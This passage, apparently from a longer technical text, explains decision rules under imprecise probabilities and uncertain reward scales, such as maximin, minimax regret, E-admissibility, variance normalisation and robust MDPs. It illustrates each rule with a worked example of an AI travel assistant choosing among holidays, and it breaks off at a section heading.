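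A convenient choice is φ(x) = −(1/α) × exp(−αx), where α measures aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the priors 0.4 and 0.7 have equal weight. The cabin is then worth 4 or 7. The table gives the sure value that the assistant would consider as good as the cabin.

| α | Cabin | Hotel | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.50 | 4.50 | Cabin |
| 0.5 | 4.98 | 4.50 | Cabin |
| 1 | 4.64 | 4.50 | Cabin |
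| 2 | 4.35 | 4.50 | Hotel |
| 5 | 4.14 | 4.50 | Hotel |
| Without limit | 4.00 | 4.50 | Hotel |

The booking changes when α passes about 1.35. As α grows without limit, the cabin's value approaches 4, its lower expectation. This illustrates why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maximin over a given set of priors as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

"A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity" argues that the main advantage of its model is that it separates beliefs from attitudes. In the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, a wide set of priors may reflect thin evidence, a cautious person or both, and the person's choices do not show which. In the smooth model, a designer can make the assistant more cautious by raising α without changing its beliefs. However, the designer must assign weights to the priors, which someone with no grounds for choosing weights would want to avoid.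 The value of α is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times as large, the change would come at an α of about 0.135.

Halpern and Leung offer a compromise that weights priors by the evidence. Every prior can start with a weight of 1. After each observation, a prior's weight becomes the probability it gave to all the evidence so far, divided by the highest probability that any prior gave it. The agent multiplies each prior's expected regret by its weight before finding the greatest. On the travel agency's two websites, 40% and 70% of customers want quiet. If 4 of 10 customers from the same unknown site want quiet, the weight of the 70% prior falls to 0.15. With regret measured against the best act under the same prior, the greatest weighted regret is 2 for the cabin, 1.5 for the hotel and 0.6 for the tour, so the assistant books the tour for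 the next customer. With unweighted priors, it would still book the cabin, because the evidence rules out neither site. As evidence accumulates, the rule approaches expected utility under the best-supported prior. Halpern and Leung stress that this works only if the process generating the observations doesn't change.

### Is maximin too cautious?

A central objection to maximin is that it focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are (Puppe and Schlag 2006). With a credal set, a single extreme prior can likewise determine the choice, as the prior about hating travel did, and adding a thousand moderate priors would make no difference. Anderson and Zachary show that when a decision consists of setting n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer. A planner who adopts maximin or minimax regret to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up relying on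 an arbitrary handful of scenarios.

Part of the reply is that a credal set can limit how likely an extreme case is without excluding it. Suppose no prior gives the person more than a 1% chance of hating travel. The lower expectations are then 4.40 for the hotel, 3.91 for the cabin and 2.92 for the tour, so the assistant books the hotel again. It would stop booking the hotel only if the designer allowed a chance above about 83%. Anderson and Zachary suggest similar limits for planners, who can require each extreme scenario to be less likely than the core scenario it is based on. A feasible reward set doesn't limit probabilities, so it lacks this protection.

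Puppe and Schlag give another reply, for the version of maximin that uses no probabilities. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than those in all other states, a person can ignore the bad states without violating the axioms usually given for the rule. Hating travel is such a state, since every trip is then worth about −5 and otherwise no trip is worth less than 0. Ignoring it loses at most 0.2 here, but would be reckless if one trip were worth −5 and another −500. The axioms allow it in both situations. Minimax regret treats them differently because it counts a bad case only to the extent that a different choice would have helped.

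Critics also claim that wide sets lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jon Williamson's argument that an agent with imprecise probabilities will find its options incomparable and be unable to act. The encyclopedia's response is that representing incomparable options is one of the reasons for using sets. Maximin avoids this form of the problem because it always selects an act, but that act may be to do nothing. Suppose the assistant can decline to book, which is worth 0 to everyone, and the set again includes certainty that the person hates travel. Every trip then has a lower expectation of about −5, so maximin leaves the person at home, whereas with the 1% limit the assistant books the hotel.

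Minimax regret recommends a trip even without the limit, because staying at home has a greatest regret of 7, reached when the probability of "quiet" is 0.7. But it recommends the tour, whose greatest regret is 4.9, over the cabin, whose greatest regret is 5. Once staying at home is an option, someone who hates travelling is worse off taking a trip, and the choice of trip again depends on a difference of 0.1 under the extreme prior.

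In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) used past data to decide who should receive a public service. Such data can mislead because people who took part may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways, such as motivation. They set a limit on how much these differences could have affected the odds of taking part, and chose the policy with the best worst case within that limit. In a study of job training, the standard method gave training to nearly everyone. The worst-case method became more selective as they raised the limit, and favoured people with more education but lower past earnings.

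In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, the standard method recommended enrolling no children, while the robust method recommended enrolling children from poorer families whose mothers had less education. By the robust method's estimates, the worst case for these children was worse if they were not enrolled than if they were. The children's actual results under each policy remain unknown.

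## E-admissibility and maximality

Maximin and minimax regret almost always select one act, even when the best act depends heavily on which prior is right. Other rules only exclude acts and may leave several. A designer can use these rules to find out which holidays are defensible before deciding how to choose among them.

### Three tests for excluding an act

An act is E-admissible (E for "expectation") if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Levi proposed this test in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974). An act is maximal if no single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Walley adopted this test in 1991, taking the term from Amartya Sen's work on collective choice. Interval dominance, the weakest of the three tests, excludes an act only if its upper expectation is below another act's lower expectation.

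In the holiday example, the cabin is best when the probability of "quiet" is 0.5 or more, and the tour is best when it is 0.5 or less, so both are E-admissible. The better of the two is always worth at least 5, so the hotel, at 4.5, is never best and is not E-admissible. But the hotel is maximal, because neither option beats it over the whole range from 0.4 to 0.7. The cabin beats it only above 0.45, and the tour only below 0.55.

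We can add a second cabin that is identical to the first except for a booking fee that lowers its utility by 1. It is worth 9 to someone who values quiet and −1 to someone who values company. Its range of expected utilities overlaps with all the others, so it survives interval dominance. It is not maximal, because the first cabin is better by 1 under every distribution.

| Act | Expected utility | Priors under which it is best | E-admissible | Maximal | Passes interval dominance |
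|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin | 4 to 7 | 0.5 to 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group tour | 3 to 6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hotel | 4.5 | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cabin with fee | 3 to 6 | None | No | No | Yes |

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, first removes any act that is never better than some other act and is worse in at least one state. This would eliminate the cabin with the fee, but not a cabin worth 10.2 to someone who values quiet and −1 to someone who values company. This second cabin passes interval dominance but is not maximal, because the plain cabin beats it under every prior below about 0.83.

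Troffaes proves that the tests are always nested in this way. If an act is best under some prior, no alternative beats it under that prior, so none beats it under every prior, and the act is maximal. If an act is maximal, no alternative's lower expectation exceeds the act's upper expectation, because that alternative would be better under every prior. Maximin's choice is also always maximal, since an act that beat it under every prior would have a higher lower expectation. But maximin's choice need not be E-admissible, as the hotel shows.

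As the credal set shrinks, the number of acts that pass each of the three tests falls or stays the same. If the person picks the quiet café and the range moves to between 0.64 and 0.86, all three tests exclude the tour and the hotel. E-admissibility and maximality leave only the plain cabin, while interval dominance also keeps the cabin with the fee, because its upper expectation of 7.6 is above the plain cabin's lower expectation of 6.4. The number of remaining acts therefore gives the designer a rough idea of how much the decision depends on the prior.

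Interval dominance is too weak to be a good final test, but it takes little computation. With 100 acts, it requires calculating 100 lower and 100 upper expectations, while maximality requires comparing each act with every other in both directions, or 9,900 calculations. Troffaes suggests running interval dominance first, since it never removes an act that a stricter test would keep.

### Is the hotel a reasonable choice?

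In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) argues that people should choose only acts that are best under at least one of the probabilities they consider permissible. Someone who believes there is one correct probability, but can't identify it, also has to reject the hotel, because either the cabin or the tour is better than the hotel whatever that probability is.

Levi's main complaint about maximality is that it ignores how good a compromise is. In Levi's example, one gamble pays 55 in one state and −45 in the other, a second gamble has the opposite payoffs, and declining both pays 0. Every probability is permissible. Whatever the probability, at least one gamble has an expected payoff of 5 or more, so declining is never best. If both gambles pay 10 less in each state, declining is best when the probability of the first state is between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility excludes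 declining in the original problem and allows it in the altered one, while maximality allows it in both. Similarly, the hotel is maximal if it is worth at least 4, but E-admissible only if it is worth at least 5.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, calls a compromise "second worst" if its expected utility is less than halfway from the worst option's to the best's at both ends of the range of priors. Such an option cannot be best under any prior in between. The hotel is second worst in this sense. At 0.4, the expected utilities run from 4 for the cabin to 6 for the tour, and the hotel is a quarter of the way up. At 0.7, they run from 3 for the tour to 7 for the cabin, and the hotel is three eighths of the way up. Levi's example is two allied leaders during the Iraq War, one of whom wants to stay and the other to leave. Both rank a phased withdrawal second,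 but if both think it closer to the worst option than to the best, Levi's rule forbids it.

Maximality has one clear advantage. It never forbids an act that is acceptable against each alternative separately, whereas E-admissibility can. The hotel is best below 0.45 if the only other option is the cabin, and above 0.55 if the only other option is the tour. Under E-admissibility, it becomes inadmissible only when all three are available. Levi accepts this because choosing an E-admissible act does not commit anyone to thinking it is better than the others.

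E-admissibility also avoids the kind of menu dependence that affects minimax regret. A new option can make an admissible act inadmissible but never the reverse. Adding the festival from the earlier example excludes the tour, because under every prior at least one of the festival and the cabin is better than the tour. Adding the festival cannot make the hotel admissible, although the hotel became the choice under minimax regret when the festival was added.

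Much of the disagreement is about whether a prior is like a state of the world. Expected utility often favours an act that is best in no state. If the hotel were worth 6 and "quiet" had a probability of 0.5, the assistant should book it, although each type of person would prefer something else. A defender of maximin can treat priors the same way, as possibilities to insure against. Levi can reject the comparison because he argued that the members of a credal set are neither true nor false, so there is no true prior to insure against. The case for insurance is therefore stronger when the range of priors reflects uncertainty about a fact, such as which website a booking came from, than when it reflects an unresolved disagreement between two designers.

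### What a coin toss changes

If the assistant can toss a fair coin between the cabin and the tour, this conflict disappears. The toss is worth 5 under every prior, so the hotel is no longer maximal. Maximin now chooses the toss, which is also E-admissible because it ties with the cabin and the tour at a prior of 0.5.

Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when every mixture of acts is available and the credal set is convex and includes its boundary. The minimax theorem from game theory explains why. For any act a, where m is a mixture of the available acts and p is a prior in the set:

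maximum over m of minimum over p of [E_p(m) − E_p(a)] = minimum over p of maximum over m of [E_p(m) − E_p(a)]

The right-hand side is the advantage over a that we can be sure of if we learn the prior before choosing an alternative. If no prior makes a best, this advantage is positive. The left-hand side is the advantage we can be sure of if we must choose one mixture in advance. Since the two sides are equal, some mixture beats a under every prior, so a is not maximal. For the hotel, the minimum on the right-hand side occurs at a prior of 0.5, where the cabin and the tour are each ahead by 0.5. The coin toss is ahead by 0.5 at every prior.

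Adding mixtures of the available acts cannot eliminate an E-admissible act. Under the prior that makes this act best, a mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the available acts, none of which exceeds that of the E-admissible act.

Whether a credal set includes its boundary matters in unusual cases. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues constructed an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* in which an act ties for best under only one prior, on the edge of the credal set. If the set leaves out that prior, the act is no longer E-admissible, yet no mixture of acts beats it under every remaining prior. A designer can avoid this problem by including the endpoints of every range.

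It is less clear that mixtures are usually available. Walley considers it reasonable to assume that they are, while Levi regards problems in which they are available as the exception. A machine can easily generate a random number, but a person may object to having their holiday decided by one. The assistant must also keep to the result, but a maximin assistant whose coin comes up "tour" would prefer to switch to the hotel.

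### Choosing among the acts that remain

Without a coin, only the cabin and the tour are E-admissible. Levi allows a further test, based on security, that selects the E-admissible act with the highest lower expectation. The cabin's lower expectation is 4 and the tour's is 3, so the assistant books the cabin. Applying the same test to the maximal acts would select the hotel, as maximin does.

For Levi, the security test expresses a secondary value that matters once expected utility cannot settle the choice. He does not think that security makes the cabin better overall, or that a rational person has to use the test. "Security" can also mean the worst possible outcome, in which case the cabin and the tour tie at 0.

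The security test brings back menu dependence. If only the cabin and the hotel are available, both are E-admissible, and the hotel is more secure (4.5 to 4). If the tour is added, the hotel is no longer E-admissible, so the assistant books the cabin. The cabin's owner could therefore win the booking by listing a tour that nobody books. Levi acknowledges that the test violates the usual consistency conditions, and attributes this to the lack of a single ranking of the acts.

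An assistant can also pick arbitrarily. This is hard to criticise for a single choice, because neither the cabin nor the tour is better under every prior.

Asking the person is often the best response. If asking has no drawbacks and the answer is reliable, the assistant can then book a holiday worth 10 to the person, whichever type they are. Without an answer, its best option is worth between 5 and 7, depending on the prior. The answer is worth at least 3 under every prior in the set, so the assistant should ask without first settling on a prior. It can also use E-admissibility to shorten the list of options it presents, leaving out the hotel, provided that "quiet" and "company" are the only possible types.

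### Unresolved conflicts of value

Levi's *Hard Choices* (1986) extends the theory to people who must act before they have settled a conflict among their values. Levi holds that a rational act only has to be admissible, which means best according to at least one permissible way of weighing the person's values. He denies the usual view that a person in such a conflict still has a single ranking of their options.

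Two permissible acts need not be equally good. In the book's example, someone who owes a debt is obliged to pay by cash or cheque rather than not pay, but the obligation leaves open how cash and cheque compare. Similarly, someone undecided between quiet and company might reasonably choose either the cabin or the tour. If every weighting is permissible, the hotel is again inadmissible, because one of the other options is always worth at least 5. Maximality and E-admissibility are the rules for gambles that match Benavoli and colleagues' choice rules for people with several utility functions.

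When both probabilities and values are unsettled, Levi pairs every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. An act is E-admissible if it is best under at least one such pair. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* explains that this lets the same standard of rationality apply to individuals and groups. A group that has not resolved its disagreements can keep all its members' probabilities and utilities.

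Suppose two friends are deciding whether to spend a week in the mountains or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 1 to each of them. Ana thinks there is a 90% chance of snow and loves it, so the trip is worth 10 to her with snow and −10 without. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of snow and hates it, so the trip is worth −10 to him with snow and 10 without. The trip has an expected utility of 8 for each of them, so both want to go.

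| Probability of snow | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's, 0.9 | 8 | −8 |
| Ben's, 0.1 | −8 | 8 |

If an assistant averages the two friends' forecasts and values, it scores the trip at 0 and ranks staying at home higher, although both friends prefer the trip. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that when two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, no compromise between them preserves every preference they share.

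Levi's rule keeps all four combinations in the table, so both going and staying are E-admissible. Staying at home is therefore permissible even though both friends would rather go. Levi defends the rule by arguing that probabilities should depend on evidence, and that a disagreement about values does not change the evidence about snow. Seidenfeld and his co-authors accept E-admissibility but disagree with Levi about which combinations belong in the set.

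The example somewhat supports Levi. The friends agree only because they make opposite forecasts, and whatever the weather, one of them will have a week worth −10. An assistant therefore has a reason not to treat their agreement as decisive. It would have a stronger reason to defer to their agreement if they disagreed about matters that affected only themselves.

### Turning down a sure gain

A rule that permits several acts can lead to trouble when an agent makes more than one choice. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, asks us to consider two bets on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow:

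- Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false.

An agent is offered bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. It knows the whole arrangement in advance, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga argues that a rational agent must take at least one.

An agent with a precise probability for H always accepts at least one of the two bets, because it would refuse A only if that probability were at least 0.6 and B only if it were at most 0.4. If an agent's probabilities instead run from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. Refusing is E-admissible for each bet considered separately, so the agent may refuse both and end up with nothing. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

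E-admissibility also permits a sure loss. If we reverse the payoffs, so that each bet wins 10 or loses 15, accepting each is still E-admissible, but the two together lose 5 for certain. Schervish and colleagues proved that the bets an agent is required to take can never combine into a sure loss under maximin, maximality or E-admissibility, but their proof does not cover bets that are merely permitted. Levi's security test would reject both reversed bets because each has a negative lower expectation. It would also reject A and B for the same reason when the agent considers them separately, so the agent would miss the sure gain.

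A natural reply is that the agent should compare whole plans. Levi gave this answer in 1999 when discussing a similar worry of Walley's.

| Plan | Expected utility if the probability of H is 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only A | 12.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| Take only B | −7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking both is better than taking neither under every prior, so taking neither is not even maximal. The other three plans are all E-admissible.

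Elga objects that having a plan gives the agent no reason to follow it when the second bet arrives. Suppose Sally, who cares only about money, has refused A and is now offered B. Her possible gains and losses from B are the same as if she had never been offered A. Elga argues that refusing B therefore cannot be irrational after she has refused A but permissible if she was never offered it. If breaking a plan costs Sally nothing, a rule against it is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Resolute choice theorists reply that people who keep to their plans do better overall.

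Maximin does not need such a rule. A maximin agent that looks ahead knows that after taking A it would also take B, because a certain 5 is better than A's lower expectation of −5. It also knows that after refusing A it would refuse B, since B's lower expectation is −7.5. It therefore takes both. Sahlin and Weirich made this point, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Elga (2012) accepted in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes the original argument. Looking ahead helps less with E-admissibility, because an agent that has refused A may still either take or refuse B.

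According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele reply more broadly that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. They think a rule can legitimately permit refusing both bets.

Sally's problem is less serious for a designer, who can choose a whole plan in advance and program the machine to carry it out, whether or not the machine would have a fresh reason to take the second bet. Cases where nobody foresees the second bet are harder. An agent who does not expect a second choice can still miss the same gain, though Levi thinks such an agent has nothing to worry about. For example, an assistant that turns down one offer in March and a complementary one in June leaves the person 5 worse off than if it had taken both.

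The assistant could prevent this by always settling such choices with the same member of its credal set, say 0.45. It would then take both bets even if it considered them months apart. But it would also act as if it had a precise prior of 0.45, which is close to Elga's objection to rules that reduce a range to its midpoint. The credal set would still help identify the choices on which the assistant should ask the person first.

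## Comparing the scales of rival value functions

Even choices between gambles don't determine the zero and unit of a person's utility function, because doubling every value or adding 5 to each gives a function that predicts the same choices. So nothing the person does can confirm that a 10 under "quiet" is worth as much as a 10 under "company".

Uncertainty about facts does not raise this problem. If the assistant knows that the person values quiet but not whether it will rain at the cabin, one utility function covers both kinds of weather. The person can show how much rain matters by choosing between a cabin with a 30% chance of rain and the hotel. "Quiet" and "company", however, are two functions with separate units, and a person who has one never has to weigh its gains against those under the other.

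### Probability times scale

Let candidate i have probability p_i, and replace its utility function u_i with k_i × u_i + c_i, where k_i is positive. The expected utility of act a becomes

EU(a) = Σ_i p_i × [k_i × u_i(a) + c_i]

EU(a) = Σ_i (p_i × k_i) × u_i(a) + Σ_i p_i × c_i

The last sum is the same for every act, so it cannot affect the choice. The LessWrong post *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* notes that rescaling a utility function can change the choice, but shifting it cannot. Probabilities and units affect the ranking of acts only through the products p_i × k_i, so doubling a candidate's unit has the same effect as doubling its probability relative to the others.

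With a prior of 0.55, the cabin is worth 5.5 and the tour 4.5. If we double every "company" value, the tour rises to 9 and the hotel to 6.5, while the cabin stays at 5.5, so the assistant books the tour. A prior of 0.38 on the original scale would produce the same ranking. The tour overtakes the cabin when the "company" unit is more than 1.22 times the "quiet" unit.

A theory the agent thinks unlikely can therefore outweigh one it thinks likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord report an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of people's happiness, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. Suppose a policy would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If people start with one unit each, the total rises by 6 billion units and the average falls by half a unit. If the two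 kinds of unit count equally, the policy has higher expected utility unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

Uncertainty about the scale can also substitute for uncertainty about the prior. Suppose a designer is sure of the 0.55 but can say only that the "company" unit is between 0.52 and 1.83 times the "quiet" unit. This range allows exactly the same rankings of the holidays as the credal set from 0.4 to 0.7. The equivalence holds for rules that compare acts under one member of the set at a time, but not for maximin, which compares numbers across members. Maximin chooses the hotel with the credal set. With the range of units, it chooses the cabin if the designer holds the "quiet" unit fixed and the tour if the "company" unit is fixed instead.

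A probability distribution over scales does not solve the problem either, because averaging needs a common unit and the designer does not have one. Suppose the "company" unit is equally likely to be half or twice the "quiet" unit. It then averages 1.25 "quiet" units, so the tour wins by 5.6 to 5.5. But the "quiet" unit is also equally likely to be half or twice the "company" unit. It averages 1.25 "company" units, so the cabin wins by 6.9 to 4.5. This is a form of the two-envelope problem.

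### How each decision rule responds

The table shows what each rule selects when the "company" rewards change in ways that don't affect a company-lover's choices. Minimax regret here compares each act with the best act under the same prior.

| Rule | Original rewards | Add 5 to each "company" reward | Double them | Triple them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility at 0.55 | Cabin | Cabin | Tour | Tour |
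| Maximin, 0.4 to 0.7 | Hotel | Cabin | Tour | Tour |
| Minimax regret, 0.4 to 0.7 | Cabin | Cabin | Tour | Tour |
| E-admissibility, 0.4 to 0.7 | Cabin, tour | Cabin, tour | Cabin, tour | Tour |
| E-admissibility, 0 to 1 | Cabin, tour | Cabin, tour | Cabin, tour | Cabin, tour |

Maximin depends on both the zero and the unit of each scale. Adding 5 to the "company" rewards raises every act's expected utility by 3 at a prior of 0.4, but by only 1.5 at 0.7. The cabin's worst prior is 0.4, so its lower expectation rises from 4 to 7. The hotel's worst prior is now 0.7, and its lower expectation rises only to 6, so maximin chooses the cabin.

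Minimax regret depends only on the unit. It subtracts one act's expected utility from another's under the same prior, so any amount added to both cancels. Doubling the "company" rewards does change the regrets, because it increases the tour's lead over the cabin from 2 to 8 at a prior of 0.4 and reduces the cabin's lead over the tour from 4 to 1 at a prior of 0.7.

E-admissibility depends on neither, provided that the set contains every weighting of the candidates. To prove this, suppose that act a is best when the candidates have weights w_i. Rescale the utility functions as before and give each candidate a new weight:

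v_i = (w_i / k_i) / Σ_j (w_j / k_j)

These weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they belong to the set. Under them, the expected utility of any act b is

Σ_i v_i × [k_i × u_i(b) + c_i] = [Σ_i w_i × u_i(b) + Σ_i w_i × c_i / k_i] / Σ_j (w_j / k_j)

The second sum in the brackets and the positive divisor are the same for every act, so the acts keep their order and a is still best. The argument also works in reverse, so no other act becomes admissible. Maximality over all weightings is equally stable, because one act is better than another under every weighting exactly when it is better under every candidate.

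A narrower set may not contain the new weights. The cabin and the tour originally tie at a prior of 0.5. Tripling the "company" rewards moves the tie to 0.75, above the range of 0.4 to 0.7, so only the tour remains admissible.

A serious drawback of allowing every weighting is that the assistant ignores how probable the candidates are. Even if a survey showed that 99% of similar customers want quiet, the tour would stay on the list. To use the survey, the assistant has to narrow the set of weightings, which requires a scale. Benavoli and colleagues' version of E-admissibility for several utility functions needs even less information, since it keeps any option that ranks first under at least one function. But it would reject a hotel worth 9 to both types of person, since each type has a favourite worth 10.

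### Giving each candidate an equal say

A designer who needs a scale can adopt a rule for setting one. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best options under rival moral theories as equally good and the worst as equally bad. The holiday example satisfies this equal-range rule, since both candidates range from 0 to 10.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the rule uses only the two extremes of each theory's scale. They imagine someone who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. Giving both theories the same range makes one lie as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony. The rule therefore forbids this person to lie to a murderer to save their own family, even if their confidence in the ban falls to 0.000001%. This happens because the ban places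 almost every act at one end of its range or the other, while everyday acts differ in utilitarian value by only a tiny fraction of utilitarianism's range.

They propose equalising the variance instead, which measures how spread out the values are across all the options:

normalised value of a = [u(a) − mean of u] / standard deviation of u

In a hypothetical list of ten holidays, "quiet" assigns 10 to five and 0 to the other five, for a standard deviation of 5. "Company" assigns 10 to one, 0 to another and 5 to the remaining eight, for a standard deviation of 2.2. Equalizing the ranges changes neither unit, since both ranges are already 10, but equalizing the variances makes the "company" unit 2.2 times as large, well above the 1.22 at which the tour starts to rank above the cabin.

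One argument for equalizing variance starts from a flat function, which values all options equally and so has no influence on the decision. A function has more influence the further it lies from a flat one, so MacAskill and colleagues rescale every function to lie the same distance away. Ordinary geometric distance corresponds to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* shows that this result depends on how one measures distance. Using the largest gap between a function and the flat one gives equal range, and adding up the absolute gaps gives a third rule, based on the average distance from the median. A second argument, from voting power, also supports variance, but only if one counts how much a theory gains by being decisive as well as how often it is decisive.

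Both rules also depend on the list of options. Suppose a website adds a party weekend worth −5 to someone who values quiet and 5 to someone who values company. Neither type would choose it, but it increases the range under "quiet" from 10 to 15. Equal range therefore makes the "company" unit 1.5 times as large relative to the "quiet" unit as before, and the assistant switches from the cabin to the tour. Equal variance has the same effect.

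Normalising over all conceivable options would prevent this, but nobody knows where a holiday ranks among all conceivable acts. Partly for this reason, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to use only the options at hand. *Statistical normalization methods* takes the opposite view, because using only the options at hand can produce circular recommendations and prevents any decision from mattering more under one theory than another. A designer could instead fix a reference list of holidays in advance, which would stop sellers from manipulating the scale, but the contents of that list would determine the exchange rate.

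Variance is also sensitive to how one counts options. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two identical versions changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. Assigning each option a size fixes this, because the two versions can then together count as much as the original did. *Statistical normalization methods* suggests using the decision-maker's prior probabilities for the options as their sizes. The problem is much like the one with uniform priors over reward functions, and a designer who normalises to avoid an arbitrary scale may need another prior to do so.

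A more basic objection is that some people care less than others. If a third type of person values the cabin and the hotel at 5 and the tour at 5.1, equal range stretches the 0.1 difference until it counts as much as the difference between someone else's best and worst holidays. MacAskill and colleagues defend an equal say only for theories that have no common measure, where there is no fact about under which one more is at stake. Two possible versions of one person's tastes may well have a common measure, and if so, the designer should look for it.

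*Intertheoretic value comparison* (Tarsney, 2018) applies this approach to moral theories, comparing those that share sufficiently strong principles. For instance, two forms of utilitarianism may agree about human welfare and differ only on whether animals count, so the value of helping a human can serve as their common unit. In the holiday example, a designer who assumes that €100 matters equally to both types can compare how much each would pay for its favourite.

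The choice of anchor still matters. *Moral Uncertainty* compares utilitarianism with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. In this example, prioritarianism values a life at the square root of its length in years. Nine more years for someone aged 16 are worth 9 on the first theory and 1 on the second (√25 − √16). For someone aged 64, they are worth 9 and about 0.54. The exchange rate is 9 to 1 if the younger person's case is the anchor and about 17 to 1 if the older person's is.

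### When rewards have no upper limit

If a demonstrator chooses optimally, any reward function that fits their behaviour still fits when multiplied by a positive constant, so the feasible reward set contains reward functions of any size. Potential shaping makes the set unbounded even for a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β is known. In their 2025 work on averaging over the feasible set, Lazzati and Metelli showed that this unboundedness can make their earlier method, which minimises worst-case regret, fail.

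In their example, a demonstrator has three actions available in a starting place and always takes the first. The machine then has to act in a new environment, where repeating the first action keeps it in the starting place. One reward function that fits the demonstration gives 0 for every action in the starting place and k per step everywhere else. Under this function, a machine that stays loses γk/(1 − γ) compared with one that leaves at once. Another feasible reward function gives k each time the machine takes the first action, and a machine that takes a different one gets nothing, so it loses k/(1 − γ). Randomising does not solve the problem, because a machine that takes the first action with probability q still loses (1 − q)k/(1 − γ) under the second function. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite maximum regret, and the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another.

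Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1 makes the regrets finite again. In the holiday example, this is equivalent to equal range, because the worst case for any act uses the largest multiple the limits allow, which stretches both "quiet" and "company" until they run from −1 to 1. The greatest regret is then 2 for the cabin and the tour and 1.1 for the hotel. Lazzati and Metelli object that it is unclear what bias these limits introduce compared with others, and that the best policy is generally hard to compute.

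They propose choosing the policy with the smallest average shortfall over a bounded part of the feasible set, giving equal weight to every reward function in that part. By Ramachandran and Amir's result, this policy is also the best one under the average reward function, or reward centroid. They bound the set by limiting both the total value of acting optimally from each situation and the loss from taking a single wrong action.

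For a Boltzmann demonstrator, the centroid has a simple formula, up to a change of zero and unit:

average reward for an action = log(how often the person takes it / how often they take their most common action)

If someone picks the quiet café 73% of the time and the busy one 27%, the formula assigns a reward of 0 to the quiet café and −1 to the busy one. With β = 1, this recovers the true difference of 1. The formula measures rewards relative to how inconsistently the person chooses, so it cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choices. If the model of behaviour is correct, the best policy under the centroid is also best under the true reward function in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli give no such guarantee for a new environment.

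The average also assumes that a unit of reward counts equally under every reward function in the set, so the limits affect the answer as a prior would. Suppose "quiet" and "company" are equally likely, but the designer allows the original rewards to be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1 under "quiet" and from 0 to 2 under "company". If all multiples within each range are equally likely, the average multiples are 0.5 and 1. The tour is then worth 5 and the cabin 2.5, the same ranking as with equal limits and a probability of 1/3 for "quiet".

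## Computing robust policies for partly known rewards

An assistant choosing among three holidays can check them one at a time, but a machine that acts repeatedly has too many policies for that. With 10 situations and 5 possible actions in each, there are almost 10 million policies (5^10), even if the machine never randomises. Applying maximin or minimax regret to such problems requires a method that finds the best policy without listing them all.

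### Why value is linear in the reward

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. In what follows, the machine knows everything except the rewards. A policy's visitation frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is then a weighted sum of the rewards:

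value = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

Suppose the holiday assistant makes one booking a year, learns nothing from the trips, and uses γ = 0.9. The years then have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which sum to 10. Booking the hotel every year is worth 45 to either type of person. If the assistant alternates between the cabin and the tour, starting with the cabin, the cabin has a frequency of 5.26 and the tour 4.74. Alternating is worth 52.6 to someone who values quiet and 47.4 to someone who values company, so it beats the hotel in both cases. If the assistant made only one booking, it could hedge like this only by tossing a coin.

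Visitation frequencies satisfy linear equations, because the agent either starts in a state or reaches it through an earlier action. Dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy. Finding the best policy for a known reward function is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same linearity to find the worst reward function for a given policy, which is also efficient if linear inequalities define the set of possible rewards. If that set is closed and bounded, some maximin policy follows the same rule at every step, though the rule may have to randomise.

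### Minimax regret over a sequence of choices

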